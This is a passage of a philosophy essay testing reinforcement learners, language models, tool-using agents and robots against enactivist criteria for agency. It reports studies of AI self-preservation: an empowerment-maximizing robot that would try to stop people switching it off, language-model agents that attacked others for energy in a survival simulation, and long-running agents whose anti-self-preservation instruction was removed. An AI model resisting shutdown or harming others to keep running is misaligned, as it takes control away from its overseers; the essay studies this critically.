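In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) challenge the enactive conditions more directly. These reinforcement learning researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system meets any of the conditions depends on choices an observer makes. For example, the observer can draw a learner's boundary around the whole program or only around the last layers of its neural network, and that choice can change which course of action counts as best for the learner. Almost any behavior also fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with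 whatever a system does. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behavior the observer treats as adaptation.

Enactivists can accept most of this about thermostats and programs. It is less convincing about bacteria, because Abel and colleagues take individuality to mean having a boundary, whereas the original condition requires that a system's own activity set it apart. A cell keeps making its membrane whether or not an observer takes notice of it. Observers do have some choices in biology too, such as whether to treat a honeybee or its colony as the individual. Still, the argument mostly shows how much depends on the observer when a system does not produce itself.

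### Attempts to supply goals from within

Some researchers try to make a program depend less on its designer by having it generate its own rewards. In work on intrinsic motivation, the reward is often for learning progress, meaning a fall in the program's prediction errors. Suppose a robot can watch a blank wall, watch a flickering screen or push a ball. It predicts the wall perfectly from the start and never gets better at predicting the flicker, but it steadily improves at predicting the ball. It therefore pushes the ball until it has little left to learn, and then looks for something else.

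The robot's program doesn't have to mention balls, so the designer's influence is less direct than with points for opening doors. But the designer still chose to reward better prediction and could have rewarded worse prediction instead. The reward is "intrinsic" only in that it does not come from an outside task. Rafiee and Sutton see such methods as a step towards standards centered on the agent, but not as autonomy in the enactive sense.

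Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, make a bolder claim for a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much an agent could affect what it will sense next:

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*S*′; *A*)

*A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is its next sensor reading. The mutual information *I* is how many bits of information the reading would give about the action. "Max" means the highest value of *I* that any way of choosing among the actions could produce in state *s*.

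If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose a robot that senses its position on a grid can move in four directions. In the open, its moves lead to four different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three different readings and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If someone switches it off, its choice of action no longer affects its reading, and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids corners and, as Guckelsberger and Salge point out, would try to stop anyone from switching it off.

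They propose that zero empowerment marks an agent's viability boundary better than a variable like battery charge does. A robot can be switched off while its battery is full, but its empowerment always drops to zero when this happens. They also argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so, and that a system which sustains itself in this circular way has organizational closure.

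The case of Scott Smith, the anesthetist whom colleagues paralyzed with curare, suggests that the proposal wrongly equates losing control with ceasing to exist. While the drug worked, no action open to him could change what he sensed, so his empowerment was zero, but he was alive and conscious, and his cells kept rebuilding themselves. Guckelsberger and Salge could answer that he would have died without the machine that kept him breathing, since by "death" they mean that an agent can no longer recover unaided. A switched-off robot cannot recover unaided either, but it can sit undamaged for a long time until someone switches it on. They acknowledge that being switched off is usually harmless for present robots, but add that decay would eventually destroy one that nobody switched back on.

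They also say that maximizing empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the formula, the robot would seek out corners. This would not be a mistake for a robot whose body lasts whatever it does, but it would soon be fatal to one that had to find food and repair itself. Empowerment might still help an agent that already has something at stake.

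Interoceptive designs start from the body's own condition. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews systems that monitor internal variables such as energy, temperature and mechanical strain, and use them to guide behavior. In one general scheme, the agent's reward is

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

The internal cost rises as the variables leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for finishing a trip, but the trip would overheat its motors at an internal cost of 4. The trip is worth 6 points if λ is 1, so the robot goes, but −2 if λ is 3, so it waits.

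Candia-Rivera hopes that such a scheme can prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal instability. The example shows that this depends on the designer's choice of λ. The designer also decides whether a robot in poor condition becomes more cautious or explores more boldly, and the review describes both options. Candia-Rivera accepts that embodied AI pursues goals that people impose on it, without "genuine concern".

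Still, a temperature limit is less arbitrary than points in a game. If a motor's windings melt at a certain temperature, a designer who sets the robot's limit above that has made a mistake by a standard that nobody chose. This improves on the simulated robots with imposed limits, but the motor is in danger only when it runs. A robot could therefore protect its motors by never moving, whereas a cell that stopped working would fall apart.

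### Language models and the three conditions

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next. A program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests such models against individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry, the three conditions that Barandiaran had helped formulate.

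They find that language models clearly fail the condition of individuality. A model does not make or maintain itself, and using it does not change its network. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it calculates. A newborn baby also depends on others for its survival, but its body turns milk into more of itself, while the electricity supplied to a computer does not help the model to build anything of its own.

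On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that engineers chose the measure of error that shaped the model, and that the model has no precarious existence that its outputs could help maintain. They call its behavior "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, but not purposeful. As evidence, they say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. That evidence is out of date, because models that reason at length before answering now often catch an error midway and go back, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A student and a model can both check a sum by the rules of arithmetic, which neither of them invented, and enactivists ask whether getting it right matters to either of them.

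Barandiaran and Almendros think language models can partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can change the conditions under which it continues. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

They also doubt that Searle's Chinese room can settle such questions at this scale. They estimate that a person calculating by hand would need about 500 million years to produce one short summary the way GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does. That makes it hard to trust our intuitions about what the person in the room would understand, but it is no reason to think that the model understands.

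People confide in language models even if the models are not agents. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) explains this by what people themselves contribute to a conversation. Enactivists call an interaction "participatory sense-making" when two agents shape each other's understanding and both remain autonomous. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, worry or disagree, and has to balance this against not wanting to hurt you. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. Cuffari and colleagues think this lack of friction leaves the human partner to make more of the meaning.

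They mention that people also supply a voice for automated insulin pumps, which look nothing like a person. The feeling of talking to someone is therefore weak evidence that someone is there. Friction from a chatbot is weak evidence too, since a company could train it to sound bored or to argue. Agency depends on whether the chatbot has anything to protect in the argument.

### When a model has tools and memory

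Companies now run language models as agents. A surrounding program lets the model search the web, run code and edit files, and feeds the results back to it. The program may also store notes for later sessions and prompt the model to plan or check its work. When Barandiaran and Almendros wrote, such agents did much worse than people on tests of extended tasks. They now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

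Such an agent has a closed loop as defined by the two equations for agent and environment. Its internal state *a* includes the text so far, and the environment *e* includes the files and websites it works on. The function *m* turns a line of its text into a command, and *s* returns the result. If the agent changes a line of code, runs a test and gets an error message, the message depends on that change and affects what it changes next. If someone secretly swapped the commands for saving and deleting a file, the agent's work would go wrong and its next inputs would be different. Like the simulated hoverfly's signals, the agent's commands have consequences even if nobody reads them.

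Calling this loop "sensorimotor" is partly a matter of definition. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether embodiment requires a robot body or a software agent with tools could count. The agent has no eyes to move, so its loop gives it no practical grasp of how a tomato looks from the side. But it has a wide and flexible grasp of how its commands change what it will read. That is much closer to the mastery sensorimotor theorists require than anything a guided missile has.

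Tools also change how Butlin's criterion applies. He denied that a model trained only to predict text is an agent, because its outputs during that training do not affect its later inputs. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks with many steps, in which an early command affects what the model reads later and whether it succeeds. A model trained this way is probably a minimal agent by his standard. By the enactive standard, the tools strengthen interactional asymmetry but do not affect individuality or normativity, because the agent loses nothing it needs when a test fails.

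### Agents that have to stay alive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language-model agents something to lose, at least within a simulation. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. They used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 by landing on a food source. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they would die if they ran out of energy and that they could kill others to take theirs, but did not tell them to survive.

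In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of trials.

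Another test told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always set out when the path was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the path crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went ahead every time. All the percentages in these two tests are multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six trials per condition. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The results show that some models behaved in a self-preserving way without being told to, but not how common this is.

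Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned this behavior from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. They also take the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its aggression under the original prompt may reflect a genuine survival instinct. Their first suggestion explains the fall without such an instinct, because a model that has learned how people write about starvation will produce desperate behavior in a story about starvation and milder behavior in a story about a game.

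When an agent "dies", the program removes its character from the grid, but the language model that chose the character's moves to keep it alive is unaffected and can play another character in the next trial. This is better evidence that nothing was at stake for the model than the change of wording. The change of wording does not prove it, since a person would also act differently on learning that a threat was only part of a game.

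Takashi Ikegami, who had earlier helped to build a simulated cell that moves towards its food, then tried with Atsushi Masumori to make the threat more real. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six language-model agents that ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet. The agents could write and run programs, publish their work and talk to people and to one another. A timer activated them regularly, so they did not have to wait for a message. Each call to a language model cost money from a limited budget, and an agent that spent everything would stop running, which the researchers counted as death.

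Each agent began a session by reading files it had helped write about who it was and how it should act. At first the timer woke the agents every five minutes, and one used most of its daily budget waking up overnight and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, this agent took the name sami and rewrote its file as a message to "the next self who wakes up".

The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave them a basic income of 15 dollars a day. On day 85 a stranger paid five dollars for a collection of sami's essays, the first income any of the agents had earned on its own.

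The agents started much more activity on their own as the experiment went on, but the researchers also encouraged them much more to do so. The agents' software originally included an instruction saying that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed that instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They made other changes too, and admit that they therefore cannot tell which behavior emerged on its own and which they had suggested. They also noticed that models that solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding the problems they must solve to keep themselves running.

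OpenLife comes closer to self-maintenance than the grid world, because computing costs real money and the agents' notes shape what they do next. An agent that earned its running costs would be working to keep its own computer on, but these agents did not earn theirs, and the researchers stepped in before the lack of money could end the experiment. Even if an agent ran out of money, its files and language model would remain intact, and a new payment could restart it. Masumori and colleagues claim neither organizational closure nor autopoiesis for the agents.

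Sami comes somewhat closer to agency on the habit-based view. Its writing produced notes that led to more writing, and eventually a little money, so some of its activities supported others. At present, a backup copy protects this pattern better than anything the agent does. The agent would have some sensorimotor autonomy if the pattern could really be lost and the agent changed its behavior to protect it.

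A system can therefore act to preserve itself without having a stake in continuing, or have a stake without acting to preserve itself. The character on the grid fights for its energy, although the model loses nothing if the character dies. The tolerant cell in the earlier example does nothing about the poor water that is killing it. To find out whether a system has a stake, we have to look at what it would lose and whether its own activity prevents that loss, since what it writes about death may only repeat what people have written. The difference matters less for safety, because a model that resists being switched off is a problem whether or not it has anything to lose.

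### A robot with a learned controller

A language model that controls a robot is part of a clearly sensorimotor loop. Figure, an American company, introduced Helix in February 2025 to control the upper body of its humanoid robots. Helix is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Within Helix, a large model trained on images and text from the internet interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary to a smaller network, which combines the summary with new camera images and sends motor commands 200 times a second.

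Suppose someone asks the robot to put a bottle in the refrigerator. The large model identifies the bottle, and the small network moves the hand towards it. If the bottle slides away, the next images show its new position and the next commands redirect the hand. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely, to produce the movements a person had made in similar situations.

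The positions in this debate disagree about such a robot as follows:

| Position | Verdict on the robot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose as negative feedback | Purposeful | It uses the remaining error to correct its reach |
| Sensorimotor enactivism | Possibly a limited perceiver | It can use what it senses with many objects and instructions |
| Teleosemantics | Its signals may be about bottles | Training kept the signals that helped it to handle objects |
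| Dennett's intentional stance | Has goals to a moderate degree | Treating it as wanting to store the bottle predicts what it does |
| Learning from consequences | Not an agent after imitation alone | It learned to copy movements, not to choose them for their results |
| Autopoietic enactivism | Not an intentional agent | It does not produce itself, and failure does not threaten it |
| Habit-based enactivism | Not yet an intentional agent | Its skills do not need practice to last, and it does nothing to protect them |
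| Searle | No intentionality of its own | It runs a program and lacks the causal powers of a brain |

Whether a robot counts as learning from consequences depends on how it was trained. In November 2025 another company, Physical Intelligence, used reinforcement learning to improve a robot model from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso. That robot learned partly from the results of its movements, so by Butlin's standard it would be a minimal agent, though someone watching the two robots might see no difference.

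Barandiaran and Almendros think such robots bring AI much closer to the embodied approaches that were once skeptical of it, but that it is too early to judge the robots' success. Rafiee and Sutton complain that robotics still often treats the body as an interface for carrying out commands, when it should help shape what the robot perceives. Better robots may well resolve both concerns, but they would not meet Jonas's objection, because even a robot that stores bottles perfectly doesn't need the bottles or the refrigerator.

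Whether these systems are agents matters to people who treat agency as a ground of moral status, because a system with its own goals may have interests that others ought to take into account. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning and language agents as possible routes to such agency, which it connects with planning, memory and learning. But if the enactivists are right, a machine could have all three abilities without anything mattering to it.
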